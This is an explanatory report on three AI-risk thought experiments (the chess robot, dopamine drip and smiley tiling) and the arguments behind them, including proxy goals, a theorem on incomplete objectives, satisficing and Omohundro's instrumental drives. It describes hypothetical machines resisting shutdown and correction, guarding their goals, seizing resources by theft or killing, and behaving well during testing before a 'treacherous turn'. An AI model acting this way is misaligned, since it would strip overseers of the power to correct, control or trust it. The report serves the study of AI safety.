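# The Gobbling Psychopath, the Dopamine Drip and the Smiley Tiling: three doomsday arguments about AI motivation

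## The three scenarios and who first described them

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often reason from short stories about machines that do great harm although nobody built them to be malicious. In one of the best known, a robot whose only goal is to win chess games stops its owners from unplugging it and takes whatever money and computing power it can reach. In another, a machine whose job is to make people happy drugs them or rewires their brains. In a third, a machine that values smiling faces fills the galaxy with microscopic pictures of them. The stories are about motivation, specifically what a machine will pursue when it can achieve the goal it was given by means its designers never considered.

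The three scenarios have different authors, but their names come from a critic. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) called them the Gobbling Psychopath, the Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip and the Smiley Tiling Berserker. Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher then at Wells College in New York State, meant the names as mockery, since he holds that a machine of this kind would contradict itself. This report shortens the last two names to Dopamine Drip and Smiley Tiling.

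### Some terms

The machines in these stories are mostly superintelligent. Luke Muehlhauser wrote the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. His working definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who describes it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". A chess program on a phone already outplays its owner by a wide margin, but only at chess. A superintelligence would outperform people by that much in science, planning and persuasion.

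A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, and an agent that maximises it picks the action with the highest average number. This average, called the action's expected utility, is the sum of each possible outcome's probability times its number. For example, a commuter who cares only about minutes lost would score a train that always takes 40 minutes at −40. A car that takes 25 minutes on four days out of five and 90 on the fifth has an average score of −(0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 90) = −38, so the commuter drives. Anything the function leaves out has no effect on the choice, so this commuter would drive even if petrol cost a month's wages.

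People often can't measure what they want, so they use a proxy, a measurable stand-in. For example, schools want pupils to understand algebra, but they count exam marks, which are no longer a good measure of understanding if a pupil learns last year's answers by heart.

An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps it achieve another goal. For example, a woman driving to see her sister stops for petrol only because she needs it to get there.

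### The chess robot

The Gobbling Psychopath first appeared as a chess-playing robot in the work of the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who wanted to show that a machine with a harmless goal can still be dangerous. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) set out to identify "drives", tendencies that are present unless the designers explicitly counteract them, that would appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design. He posted the paper on his website on 30 November 2007, and a revised version appeared in February 2008 in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with the breadth of human ability). Omohundro (2008) opens the revised version by asking, "Surely no harm could come from building a chess-playing robot, could it?" He answers that, without special precautions, the robot will resist being switched off, try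 to break into other machines and copy itself, and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

When Loosemore quoted this answer in 2014, he replaced Omohundro's "it", which referred to the chess robot, with "[the AGI]". The substitution is not exactly unfair, because Omohundro did intend the point to apply to goal-driven systems in general, but it hides how modest the original example was.

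Omohundro also explained the idea in a ten-minute talk at a workshop after the conference in Memphis on 3 March 2008. Ron Arkin, who works on the ethics of military robots, had ended his talk by guessing that some listeners would rather hear about chess machines. In the published transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), Omohundro replies that even chess robots can do harm, and that a carelessly designed one would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". He therefore made the comparison with a psychopath six years before Loosemore introduced his label.

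Five years later, Omohundro (2013) told the story more fully in *Rational agents have universal drives*. He gave the robot a utility function that rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. An unplugged robot plays no more games, so a future in which somebody unplugs it scores very low, and preventing that becomes an instrumental goal. If the robot predicts that the roboticist will keep trying, stopping him permanently becomes another, and the function has no penalty for murder. The robot also needs computing power for its algorithms and would benefit from money for chess books and tutors, which is why it turns to break-ins and bank robberies. It would resist even a mild correction, such as being altered to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

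In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reduced the core of this argument to one sentence that, he reported, his nine-year-old nephew could explain to friends. If your goal is to play good chess, and you can't play when unplugged, "then you should try to keep yourself from being turned off". He claims that the same reasoning applies to almost any other goal.

### The drip and the jars

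Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often writes for general readers, introduced the Dopamine Drip scenario in "Moral Machines", a 2012 *New Yorker* article. He imagined an all-powerful computer, programmed to maximise human pleasure, that "might consign us all to an intravenous dopamine drip", in the words that Loosemore quotes. Dopamine is a chemical messenger in the brain that popular writing associates with pleasure. Marcus added that almost any easy solution ends up as some version of the Sorcerer's Apprentice, with a genie that delivers what people asked for and not what they truly desire.

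In Muehlhauser's version, in MIRI's FAQ, a superintelligence is programmed to maximise human happiness. It could build and maintain a utopia that caters to all the complicated whims of human beings as they are. Or, rather than drug people, it could rewire their brains so that they are happiest "sitting quietly in jars". Both routes would make people happy, so the goal allows either, but Muehlhauser's point is that rewiring might be easier.

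The wording of this passage has varied. Loosemore quotes Muehlhauser as writing of a machine successfully designed "with motivations of benevolence towards humanity", while the text on MIRI's website has "superficially benevolent motivations". The website's version is a little less startling, because the machine that puts people in jars is only superficially benevolent. The image is probably older than 2013, the year Loosemore gives for the FAQ. Muehlhauser first announced the document on the discussion site LessWrong as the *Singularity FAQ*, when MIRI was still the Singularity Institute, and a reader there complained that the image of humans in jars appeared twice in almost identical language.

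A scenario similar to the jars appears in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, a paper Muehlhauser wrote with his colleague Louie Helm. They argued that it is difficult to specify what people want. They imagined an immensely powerful and perfectly literal machine, the Golem Genie, which maximises pleasure by filling the universe with trillions of digital minds, each running a single pleasant experience in a loop. Unlike the jars, this scenario leaves out existing people, which brings it close to the tiny smiles.

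Loosemore later explained his own label by describing a "Nanny AI gone amok". In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he stressed that the nanny has good intentions, since it wants to make people happy, but that the program behind that aim has consequences nobody foresaw.

### From a proposal about happiness to a galaxy of smiles

The Smiley Tiling came from a plan to make machines safe. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wrote a column on visualisation for the magazine *Computer Graphics* and devoted one instalment, *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001), to machine intelligence. He doubted that anyone could control super-intelligent machines with rules like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being. He wrote that laws are always ambiguous, and he disliked the prospect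 of "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes".

He wanted the machines to have emotions instead, above all an unconditional love for all humans. He described two stages for building this in. Engineers would first make fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what these machines learned into more complex machines as innate values, so that human happiness reinforces what the machine has just done and unhappiness discourages it. The machines could also learn to predict future happiness, and to value measures of quality of life such as health and wealth.

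Smiles were only one of several signals in Hibbard's design. He also warned against reducing the values to one number, because a machine that maximised average human happiness might have its behaviour reinforced when unhappy people died. He preferred the model of a mother who values each of her children and gives her attention where it is needed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, used the proposal as a cautionary example in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book Bostrom was editing. Yudkowsky circulated a draft in 2006. He imagined training a neural network (a program that learns from examples) to tell smiling human faces from frowning ones, and asked whether it would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class as a human smile. If a superintelligence had that network for its values, he asked, "would the galaxy end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces?"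 Hibbard (2006) reproduces this passage in *Reply to AIRisk*.

Yudkowsky called this a technical failure, meaning that the code runs exactly as written but does not do what the programmers think it does. The published chapter, which Loosemore quotes, adds that the machine appears to work while it is weak, because real human smiles are the only ones it can bring about. Later it becomes superhumanly intelligent and builds its own nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. It can then make any number of objects that its network classes as smiles.

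Hibbard answered the draft within days or weeks of its release. In a message of 5 June 2006, he protested that Yudkowsky had confused his idea with failed neural-network experiments by the US Army and had assumed a poor implementation of it. Hibbard expected that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, machines would recognise human expressions better than people do. He also complained that Yudkowsky was criticising an outdated version of his proposal. In 2004, Hibbard had replaced the hard-wired recogniser with one that keeps learning, reinforced by the agreement of the people it currently recognises. In *Reply to AIRisk*, he added the charge of contradiction that Loosemore took up eight years later.

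In 2011 Yudkowsky returned to the example and made it more precise. In a passage that Loosemore also quotes, he imagined giving the network a million training images, none of which showed a molecular smiley face. The simplest boundary around all the positive examples might still include some molecular smiley faces that the machine could engineer. Even if the boundary excluded all of them, along with nanometre-sized dolls of smiling humans, he argued that the machine would still convert the available matter into as many smiling human faces as possible.

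### The names, and the order of events

Loosemore's paper was part of the Spring Symposia of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), held at Stanford University on 24–26 March 2014. He published two more versions, with changes. In the one for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he wrote of "a psychopathic machine that gobbles everything in the universe", which is the nearest he came to explaining the label. He also attributed to Omohundro the belief that every AI will turn out this way however well its makers design it, although the sentence he had just quoted from Omohundro begins with the words "Without special precautions".

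In order of date:

- 2001: Hibbard proposes machines that value signs of human happiness.
- 2004: Hibbard replaces his fixed recogniser with one that keeps learning.
- June 2006: Hibbard objects to Yudkowsky's draft and its molecular smiley faces.
- November 2007 to March 2008: Omohundro posts, revises and presents the chess robot.
- 2008: Yudkowsky's chapter comes out.
- 2011: Yudkowsky restates the smiley-face argument with the million training images.
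- 2012: Marcus writes of the dopamine drip, and Muehlhauser and Helm of the Golem Genie.
- 2013: Omohundro retells the chess story at length. Loosemore's citation of the FAQ with the jars bears this year.
- March 2014: Loosemore names the three scenarios.
- July 2014: IEET carries his revised version.
- 2015: Loosemore brings out a further revision on LessWrong.

### Five premises

The three stories look different but share a structure. The machine has a fixed goal that differs from what people want. It searches widely for the plan that scores best, and it has the power to carry that plan out. Nothing along the way leads it to revise the goal.

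| Premise | Gobbling Psychopath | Dopamine Drip | Smiley Tiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | Win as many chess games as possible | Maximise human pleasure or happiness | Produce what a trained network classes as a smile |
| Gap | By omission only: the goal covers chess and nothing else | Happiness leaves out other things people want | Smiles stand in for happiness, and the network's verdict stands in for smiles |
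| Wide search | Reaches theft, break-ins and killing | Reaches rewiring as an easier route than utopia | Reaches objects unlike anything in the training images |
| Power | Enough to defeat an unplugging, and more for the rest | Control over every human body | Nanotechnology on the scale of a galaxy |
| No revision | Derived from the goal: a changed function means less chess | Derived in the same way, since Muehlhauser follows Omohundro here | The machine runs its code as written |

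Omohundro's chess robot has the right goal, in the sense that its makers want good chess and it pursues good chess. The harm comes from the means it uses. If it had all the computers and money it could use, and nobody tried to unplug it, it would play chess as its makers wanted. Unlimited resources and no opposition wouldn't help the people in Muehlhauser's jars, because a machine that maximises happiness by rewiring brains is aiming for that result, not producing it as a side effect. The Gobbling Psychopath therefore needs only a goal that leaves out other things people want, while the Dopamine Drip and the Smiley Tiling both need a goal that gets what people want wrong.

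The scenarios also differ in how far the machine's goal is from what people wanted. People on Marcus's drip do feel pleasure, at least if the story's neurology is right, but pleasure was only a proxy for a good life. In Yudkowsky's galaxy, nobody needs to feel anything, or even exist. The machine's goal there is two steps from what Hibbard cared about, because a network's output is a proxy for smiles, which are a proxy for happiness.

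The scenarios also differ in how capable the machine must be, and so do the parts of a single scenario. A robot might keep itself running by a fairly modest trick, whereas tiling a galaxy takes abilities that no one has. Resistance to the off switch could therefore appear in far weaker machines than the rest of the chess scenario requires.

A small change in the chess robot's goal can turn one kind of scenario into the other. In the Memphis talk, Omohundro pointed out that the robot will have an internal register that counts its wins. If its designers define utility as the number in that register, the robot can increase the number without playing chess. He compared this to the laboratory rats that pressed a lever to stimulate their own pleasure centres and refused food. If the designers define utility by what happens in the world, he said, the problem does not arise, and the robot really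 does want to play chess.

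## The argument that a misstated goal leads to the drip or the smiley faces

The Dopamine Drip and the Smiley Tiling illustrate the same argument, which Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser and Helm, and Bostrom have made in somewhat different forms. People value many things, and any short statement or finite set of examples leaves some of them out. A machine that searches hard for the outcome with the highest score will tend to find one that scores well but conflicts with those values, because such outcomes can score higher than anything people would actually choose. This requires no malice and no bug in the code. If the argument is right, a better planner with the same goal produces a worse result.

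### What a wish leaves out

Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, begins the argument with an imaginary device that has no intelligence. A wheelchair user's elderly mother is inside a burning building, and nobody is near enough to help. He owns an Outcome Pump, which contains a tiny time machine that resets time until a specified outcome occurs. From his point of view, whatever he specifies happens by some physically possible route.

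The Pump doesn't take instructions in English, so the owner has to define the outcome with its scanners. He holds up a photograph of his mother's head and shoulders, has the device identify the body attached to them, and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, rapidly increasing that distance.

The device also has an Emergency Regret Button. Every wish automatically gives an enormous penalty to futures in which the owner presses the button, which is meant to rule out anything he would hate. When he reaches for it, a burning beam falls on him before he can press it. The penalty applies to pressing the button and not to the regret itself, so the safeguard has the same defect as the wish.

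Suppose the man making the wish forbids explosions, and his mother instead falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. He could forbid that too, but each ban covers only one of his many judgments. He wants his mother alive, uninjured and not terrified. He would give up the family dog to save her but not another person, and he may be unsure about a convicted murderer. Yudkowsky concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." He grants that a finite description of all these judgments exists, but he doesn't think it is short.

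In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky complained that people were citing the story as a claim that machines would find human values hard to understand. He wrote that the story is about the algorithmic complexity of those values, roughly the length of the shortest program that would reproduce a person's judgments. That length matters because it measures how much information the designers have to get into the machine's goal, by whatever method.

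It is harder to show that the description is long. *Complexity of value*, an explanatory article on the same idea, starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people value and asserts that nobody could encode it in a page of Python code. The article admits that this can't be shown definitely without first settling what makes something valuable. Its main evidence is that the list has more than one item, and that many items seem to have no simple definition that separates the good cases from the bad.

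Muehlhauser and Helm looked for firmer evidence in psychology. In one experiment they cite, researchers showed men two photographs of women's faces, asked which was more attractive, then handed them the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice. Sometimes the researchers swapped the photographs by sleight of hand. Very few of the men noticed, and the rest readily explained a choice they had never made. One said he liked "her smile", although he had picked a solemn face. Muehlhauser and Helm also cite brain research that describes pleasure as a "gloss" that certain regions add to a sensation, and the value of an option as the product of several processes.

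The experiment is good evidence that people describe their own preferences badly, but people can be bad at describing something simple. The brain research comes closer, though complicated machinery can also compute a simple quantity. The premise rests mostly on counterexamples, which is where Muehlhauser and Helm begin. Their Golem Genie gives people fifty years to come up with a consistent set of moral principles, which it will then enforce throughout the universe. They ascribe two properties to it:

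- **Superpower:** the genie can reshape reality, so it achieves its goals by efficient methods that nobody expects.
- **Literalness:** the genie recognises only precise specifications of rules and values, and has none of what people call common sense.

Neither property is very alarming without the other. Ordinary software is literal, but its mistakes are mostly a nuisance because it can do so little. A powerful genie with common sense would do roughly what people meant. If a genie has both properties, each of the standard moral theories goes wrong as its goal. A genie that minimises suffering could painlessly kill everyone, since nobody would then suffer. Adding rules to the goal doesn't solve this, because a rule against harm needs a definition of harm, and a definition in terms of pain leads back to the drugs and the surgery.

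Muehlhauser and Helm concede that they can't show this for every moral theory. They don't think the problem is hopeless, and suggest giving the machine the values people would have if they knew more and had reflected longer. They limit their argument to machines whose utility functions assign value to states of the world, and explicitly exclude systems that only maximise a reward signal.

### Why a million labelled faces leave the question open

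Designers who can't write down what they want could show the machine examples instead. This was Hibbard's plan, and Yudkowsky (2008) explains in *Magical Categories* why he expected it to fail. He begins with an old story about the US Army, which may not be true and for which he never found a source. Researchers had 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained a neural network on half of each set, and it classified all the rest correctly. When the Pentagon tested it on new photographs, it did no better than chance. The network had learned to recognise the weather, because the researchers had taken the tank pictures on cloudy days and the others on sunny days.

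The researchers had properly held back half of the photographs to test the network. But those photographs had the same coincidental weather pattern, so the test could only show that the network worked on photographs like those it had already seen.

A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. If a concept is any rule that answers yes or no for every image, there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. Each labelled image rules out half of the remaining concepts. After a million labels, an enormous number are still left, and exactly half of them answer yes for any image that hasn't been labelled. The labels alone therefore give no information about a new image. The learner's answer depends on its inductive bias, which is its built-in tendency to prefer some rules, such as simple ones, over others that fit the labels equally well.

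Yudkowsky imagines a machine trained on three smiles marked as positive and on frowns, cats, a boat and a car marked as negative. It later encounters galaxies, nanofactories and molecular smiley faces. A rule that accepts only human smiles and a rule that also accepts molecular ones both agree with every label in the training data, so the labels alone don't determine which rule the machine learns. Trained classifiers can still recognise new human faces because their inductive bias suits the task and the new faces resemble the old ones. A molecular smiley face resembles them only in some respects.

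People see at once that the second rule is wrong, and Yudkowsky argues that this is because they know what the category is for. Someone sorting paintings into smiling and frowning would count the *Mona Lisa* as smiling, although she is only paint. Hibbard found it obvious that a tiny picture doesn't count because he was thinking about what he wanted a machine to produce, and the photographs don't contain that purpose.

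Hibbard had replied that a superintelligence would be far better at recognition than this. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Two draft papers*, answered that a network the size of a galaxy could have learned from the same tank photographs and produced "exactly the same result". That claim is too strong, because by his own reasoning the photographs fit both rules, so a better learner might well have settled on tanks. The argument does show that designers can't tell from a high score on ordinary faces which rule the system has learned. Finding out how real classifiers treat strange objects requires experiments.

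Good behaviour during testing has a similar weakness. Suppose one machine values human happiness and another values whatever its network classes as a smile. While they are weak, both can get what they value only by pleasing the people around them, so both tell jokes and run errands, and no test of their behaviour distinguishes them. Yudkowsky (2015), in *The Value Loading Problem*, describes this as a period in which the method seems to be "experimentally validated". The machines start to behave differently when the second can build molecular pictures of smiles. Nobody will have corrected it on such pictures, because it couldn't make them before, and it can now make so many that they far outweigh the programmers' frowns.

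A reader of *Magical Categories* pointed out another reason why testing might go well. A machine that counts smiles and can plan would gain very little from its programmers' smiles compared with the smiles it could manufacture later, so its main reason to behave well would be to stop the programmers from interfering. Bostrom calls it a "treacherous turn" when such a machine stops pretending. Yudkowsky's explanation assumes less about the machine, which only has to be unable to take the harmful option during testing.

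Even a perfect recogniser of human smiles wouldn't fix the original plan, because the machine could still mass-produce smiling faces. Yudkowsky thought Hibbard's 2004 revision would fail in the same way, with the machine mass-producing whatever it classed as programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms, which are easy to make.

### Where the highest scores are

So far the argument shows only that a gap between goal and values is likely. The gap needn't matter much if the machine never ends up in a situation where the two conflict. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, considers a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness, and notes that similar problems arise for justice, freedom or democracy. He calls the bad outcome perverse instantiation, which means achieving a goal as stated in a way that defeats the purpose of the people who stated it.

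In a summary for IEET, John Danaher describes Bostrom's main example, in which programmers tell an AI to make people smile and it paralyses their facial muscles into a grin. The programmers change the goal to exclude direct interference with the muscles, so the AI stimulates the part of the brain that controls those muscles. If the goal is to make people happy, the AI implants electrodes in their pleasure centres. Bostrom thinks programmers overlook such methods because people habitually filter them out before considering them, and a machine may not.

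The lack of a filter explains why a machine might consider paralysis, but the machine would choose it only if it took fewer resources than other ways of meeting its goal. An example with invented numbers illustrates how large that advantage could be. Suppose a network scores each object from 0 to 1 for how much it looks like a smile, and the machine tries to maximize the total score using a limited supply of matter.

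| Object (invented numbers) | Mass | Score | Score per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling person | 70 kg | 0.98 | 0.014 |
| Molecular picture of a smile | 10^−18 kg | 0.6 | 6 × 10^17 |

The network classifies the person correctly and gives the picture an uncertain score, but the picture still scores about 4 × 10^19 times as much per kilogram. Perfect accuracy on real faces would raise the person's score from 0.98 to 1 and hardly change the ratio. For people to score higher per kilogram, the network would have to score the picture below about 1.4 × 10^−20, which would require near-total certainty about an object unlike anything in its training data.

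The result depends on how the goal uses the scores. If only objects scoring above 0.9 count, the picture at 0.6 is worth nothing, and the machine looks for the lightest object that passes. A one-gram figurine that passed would still beat a person by 70,000 to one for the same mass. If the goal is the share of living people who are smiling, neither pictures nor figurines help, and the machine returns to Bostrom's example of making people smile by controlling their facial muscles. The tiling therefore requires a goal that adds up scores over any object the machine can make.

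Happiness per unit of effort works in much the same way. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a utopia takes 1,000 hours of machine labour per person per year and keeps each person at 0.9 on a happiness scale with a maximum of 1. Rewiring somebody's brain takes 100 hours, plus 10 hours a year for upkeep, and keeps that person at 1. Over fifty years, the utopia yields 45 points for 50,000 hours, or 0.0009 points an hour. Rewiring yields 50 points for 600 hours, or about 0.083 points an hour, more than ninety times as much. Even if rewired people only reached 0.5, rewiring would yield about 46 times as much happiness per hour as the utopia.

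Muehlhauser and Helm discuss a machine that satisfies desires rather than one that produces happiness, and they give two reasons to expect that changing people's desires would be easier than satisfying the ones they already have. People's preferences are inconsistent, so no world could satisfy all of them as they stand. Different people's preferences also conflict, since two people can't both win the same election. A machine that rewires everybody to want nothing except to lie on the ground avoids both problems.

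Needing fewer hours of labour matters only if the machine can use the hours it saves on something its goal counts. If the goal covers only people now alive and labour is plentiful, the saving is irrelevant and the choice depends on the difference between 0.9 and 1. If happiness counts wherever it occurs, the machine can use the saved hours to make new minds. Bostrom describes how it could make each mind with fewer resources by leaving out memory, language and perception, reusing stored results for common computations, and having many minds share most of their machinery. Each of these savings would produce more pleasure from the same resources but make the minds less recognisably like people.

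In the general argument, an outcome's score is its real value plus an error. Among familiar options the errors are mostly small, because testing would have revealed large ones. A wider search adds untested options, whose errors could be any size, so it becomes more likely that the top-scoring option ranks first because of its error. The conclusion doesn't follow if every strange option within reach scores badly, or if nothing scores much higher than the good options. Yudkowsky also holds that a nearly right goal would be almost as dangerous, but the argument for these two scenarios doesn't depend on that claim.

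### A theorem about incomplete goals

Economists have long studied a similar problem in contracts, which can't specify what each party should do in every circumstance. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares designers of AI with the people who draft such contracts. Both have to turn what they intend into something they can write down. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a mathematical model to work out when an incomplete goal leads to disaster.

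The model describes the world by L numbers, one for each thing a person values, and more of each is always better. A constraint limits which combinations are possible. Everything the person values uses some of the same resources, so once these run out, more of one thing means less of another. Each number also has a minimum. The person gives a robot a proxy utility function that rises with some of the numbers and leaves out at least one. The robot changes the world step by step, always within the constraint, until the proxy reaches its maximum. If there is no maximum, the proxy rises without limit.

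The first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, everything the proxy leaves out is at its minimum. If an omitted quantity were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase something the proxy does count. That would raise the proxy score, so the state wouldn't be final.

This need not be a catastrophe. In the paper's own example, the designer of a recommendation system cares about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best possible result is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If nothing can fall below zero and the system maximises only revenue and engagement, it ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1. The designer has lost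 nearly a third of the possible value, which is bad but not catastrophic.

The second theorem gives a condition under which fully optimising an incomplete proxy of the kind described can drive utility down to any chosen level or below. The condition is that, for every level of utility, the set of states that are both possible and at least that good is compact. Compact here means closed and bounded, so pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. If the condition holds, full optimisation brings utility down to the chosen level or below as long as at least one omitted number has a low enough floor. (If the world never settles, utility may recover for a while but keeps falling back.) The condition is also necessary. If it fails, the robot can fully optimise some incomplete proxy without this guaranteed loss.

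A two-part example, with invented functions, shows what the floor does. Let p be pleasure and f be freedom, with p + f no greater than 10, and let utility be −e^(−p) − e^(−f). People with this utility function care less and less about each extra unit of something they already have, and mind its loss more and more. The best they can do is 5 of each, with a utility of about −0.013. A robot that maximises only pleasure takes freedom down to its floor:

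| Lowest possible freedom | Pleasure | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −1 |
| −5 | 15 | −148 |
| −10 | 20 | −22,026 |

If utility were p + f, the robot would still destroy freedom, but it would replace each unit with a unit of pleasure worth exactly as much, so utility would stay at 10. The theorem doesn't apply in that case because the set of acceptable states isn't bounded.

Anyone who applies the theorem to the Dopamine Drip must therefore defend several assumptions about the real world. The goal must stay fixed and leave out something people value. Pleasure must compete with the omitted things for resources, as it does if respecting people's wishes takes the machine effort. There must be some loss of the omitted things that no amount of pleasure can make up for, which a thorough hedonist would deny, since for a hedonist the proxy leaves nothing out. The machine must also be able to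 reduce freedom, or whatever else the goal omits, to a very low level, and it must keep optimising until it does. These last two assumptions amount to the great power and wide search that the stories ascribe to their machines. The theorem assumes both, so it can't be evidence that a real system would have them.

The Smiley Tiling fits the model less well. In the model, the proxy counts only things people value, and the harm comes only from what it leaves out. But nobody values a molecular smiley face, which the network counts by mistake. The theorem covers only omissions, so a defender of the Smiley Tiling still needs the argument in *Magical Categories* to account for the mistake.

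Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examined changes in how the robot or the person behaves. If the robot keeps every omitted number exactly where it was, the person's utility rises whenever a suitable proxy does. But it is hard to get a robot to leave many things unchanged when nobody has listed them.

Alternatively, the person can replace the proxy at regular intervals, or switch the robot off. This doesn't guarantee any benefit, because a wasteful robot might destroy much of something valuable for a tiny gain in the proxy before the person can react. If the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough, the person can keep choosing proxies made up of whatever matters most at the time, and each round brings an improvement until the most important things matter equally. This solution assumes the robot doesn't prevent the person from changing its goal, so it gives up the premise of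 no revision.

### Settling for good enough

The theorem also assumes that the robot maximizes its score. It could instead satisfice, which means accepting any result above some threshold. In the example of pleasure and freedom, if the robot stops once pleasure reaches 7, freedom can stay at 3, and utility is about −0.05, close to the best possible. However, a state with pleasure at 7 and freedom at −10 also meets the threshold. Satisficing removes the incentive to sacrifice freedom, but it doesn't prevent the robot from doing so.

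The same is true of smiles. If the goal is a total score of 1,000, then 1,021 smiling people are enough, and so are 1,667 molecular pictures weighing less than two trillionths of a gram altogether. Both plans satisfy the goal equally, so the outcome depends on which one the machine finds first. A search that starts from ordinary actions and stops at the first success would probably arrive at jokes long before nanotechnology. But a search for the plan that reaches the threshold with the fewest resources would lead back to the pictures, because it is still optimising, now for resource use.

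Bostrom argues that even a modest target can lead to unlimited effort. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to his book, describes an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it can always become slightly more certain that there are ten, and it has nothing else to do. In the version Danaher quotes, the target is a million, and the AI keeps making paperclips because it never assigns exactly zero probability to having failed.

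This works against a machine that maximises the probability of having reached its target, which is a maximiser with a small target, but not against one that stops when it is 95 per cent sure. According to Danaher, Bostrom replies that nothing guarantees the second machine would reach 95 per cent by a method people would find sensible. Danaher admits that he doesn't know what to make of this. The reply is certainly weaker, because Bostrom no longer gives a reason why the machine would do something extreme and only points out that nothing rules it out.

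Some members of the reading group proposed stricter limits, such as a fixed allowance of energy or a boundary the machine may not cross. One suggested asking for ten paperclips "without killing people or otherwise disturbing or destroying the world", and argued that a machine that can't understand the second part of the request can't be said to understand the first. This is a fair point about a machine that interprets whole sentences. But if the designers have to specify every term, "disturbing the world" is much harder to define than "paperclip", because it requires the whole list of things people would mind losing. An energy allowance avoids that list, since the designers can measure energy without defining anything people value, but it also limits how much good the machine can do.

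## The argument that almost any goal leads to seizing resources

The chess robot has the goal its makers intended, so the argument about misstated goals doesn't explain why anyone should fear it. Omohundro argues that a few things help with nearly any goal, such as staying switched on, keeping the same goal, and having more computing power and energy. He concludes that a machine that plans well will pursue these things, even if it has to take resources from people. Loosemore rejects this claim as part of his argument that such a machine would contradict itself. Other critics accept much of Omohundro's reasoning but doubt that a capable machine has to be this kind of agent.

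### From a goal to the drives

Omohundro assumes that an AI system has goals that it tries to achieve by acting, and that it can look ahead well enough to predict the results of its actions. Words like "want" are shorthand in this argument. Salib (2026), explaining his own use of such words in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, says that his argument does not require an AI to really have mental states, because a sufficiently capable agent will act as if it had them.

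Such a system can change its own software or hardware. A chess program needs to discover a faster search method only once to play better in every later game, so self-improvement is usually very valuable. Designers could lock the system out of its own code or give it an aversion to changing itself. Omohundro expects both to fail, because any barrier to the system's goal is another problem for it to solve. A robot with an aversion to editing its code could build an improved copy of itself, hand difficult calculations to an outside assistant, or add a new programmable layer on top of the old code.

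Changing itself is also risky for the system, since a small mistake could alter its goals and make all its later actions work against its current goals. Omohundro therefore expects it to study its own design and state its goals explicitly. If it has several goals, such as playing both chess and checkers, it must also decide how much of one to give up for the other, which a utility function lets it do.

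The system will protect its utility function. Omohundro imagines an arsonist rewriting a book-loving agent's goals so that it loves burning books. By the agent's current goals, this is worse than being destroyed, because a destroyed agent would only stop collecting books. He expects systems to store their goals in several places and check them for errors. But an agent might change its own goals by adding a taste for revenge, then reveal the change to deter an enemy. In his later account, he adds that a system may accept a change if the alternative is worse. The chess robot, for example, should agree to spend some of its time on checkers if its only other choice is to lose power for good.

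A system that protects its own goals won't necessarily build other systems that share them. Omohundro gives the example of a chess robot that builds a helper whose only goal is to find better sorting algorithms. He also considers designers who try to prevent a robot population explosion by making each robot want only one offspring. Unless the designers are careful, a robot could satisfy this goal by building one offspring that wants many of its own.

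A system also has to protect the way it measures success. Eurisko, an AI program from 1976, rated its own rules by how often they contributed to good results. One rule only found highly rated rules and listed itself among the rules that had proposed them, which earned it a very high rating. Omohundro expects a machine whose goal is real success to guard against rules like this.

The arguments for self-protection and the pursuit of resources need fewer steps. Most goals are less likely to be achieved if somebody switches the system off. Every computation and physical action uses space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work), and more of these helps with almost any goal. A system can get them through exploration and trade, or through theft, fraud and murder. If its goals don't take other people into account, it has no reason to prefer trade unless trade uses fewer resources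 or is safer. Omohundro thinks the drive to use resources efficiently is mostly benign. This drive leads a system to compress its data, improve its algorithms and move resources between its parts until an extra unit would be equally useful in any of them.

The drives can conflict. Suppose an upgrade would raise the chess robot's expected wins from 800 to 1,000 but might corrupt its goal so that it never plays chess again. The upgrade is worthwhile only if the chance of corruption is below 20%. Omohundro expects careful analysis to make such changes safe enough, while Salib's title denies that AI will want to improve itself. Much depends on whether a machine can check the goals of a more intelligent successor better than people can.

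Omohundro's evidence from human behaviour is weak. He points to the billions of dollars that people spend on self-improvement. *AI prediction case study 5* argues that people who don't want to improve themselves in his sense should count as evidence against the drive. The claim that AI systems will differ from humans in this respect needs support, and the study finds no real evidence for it in Omohundro's paper.

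### Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis
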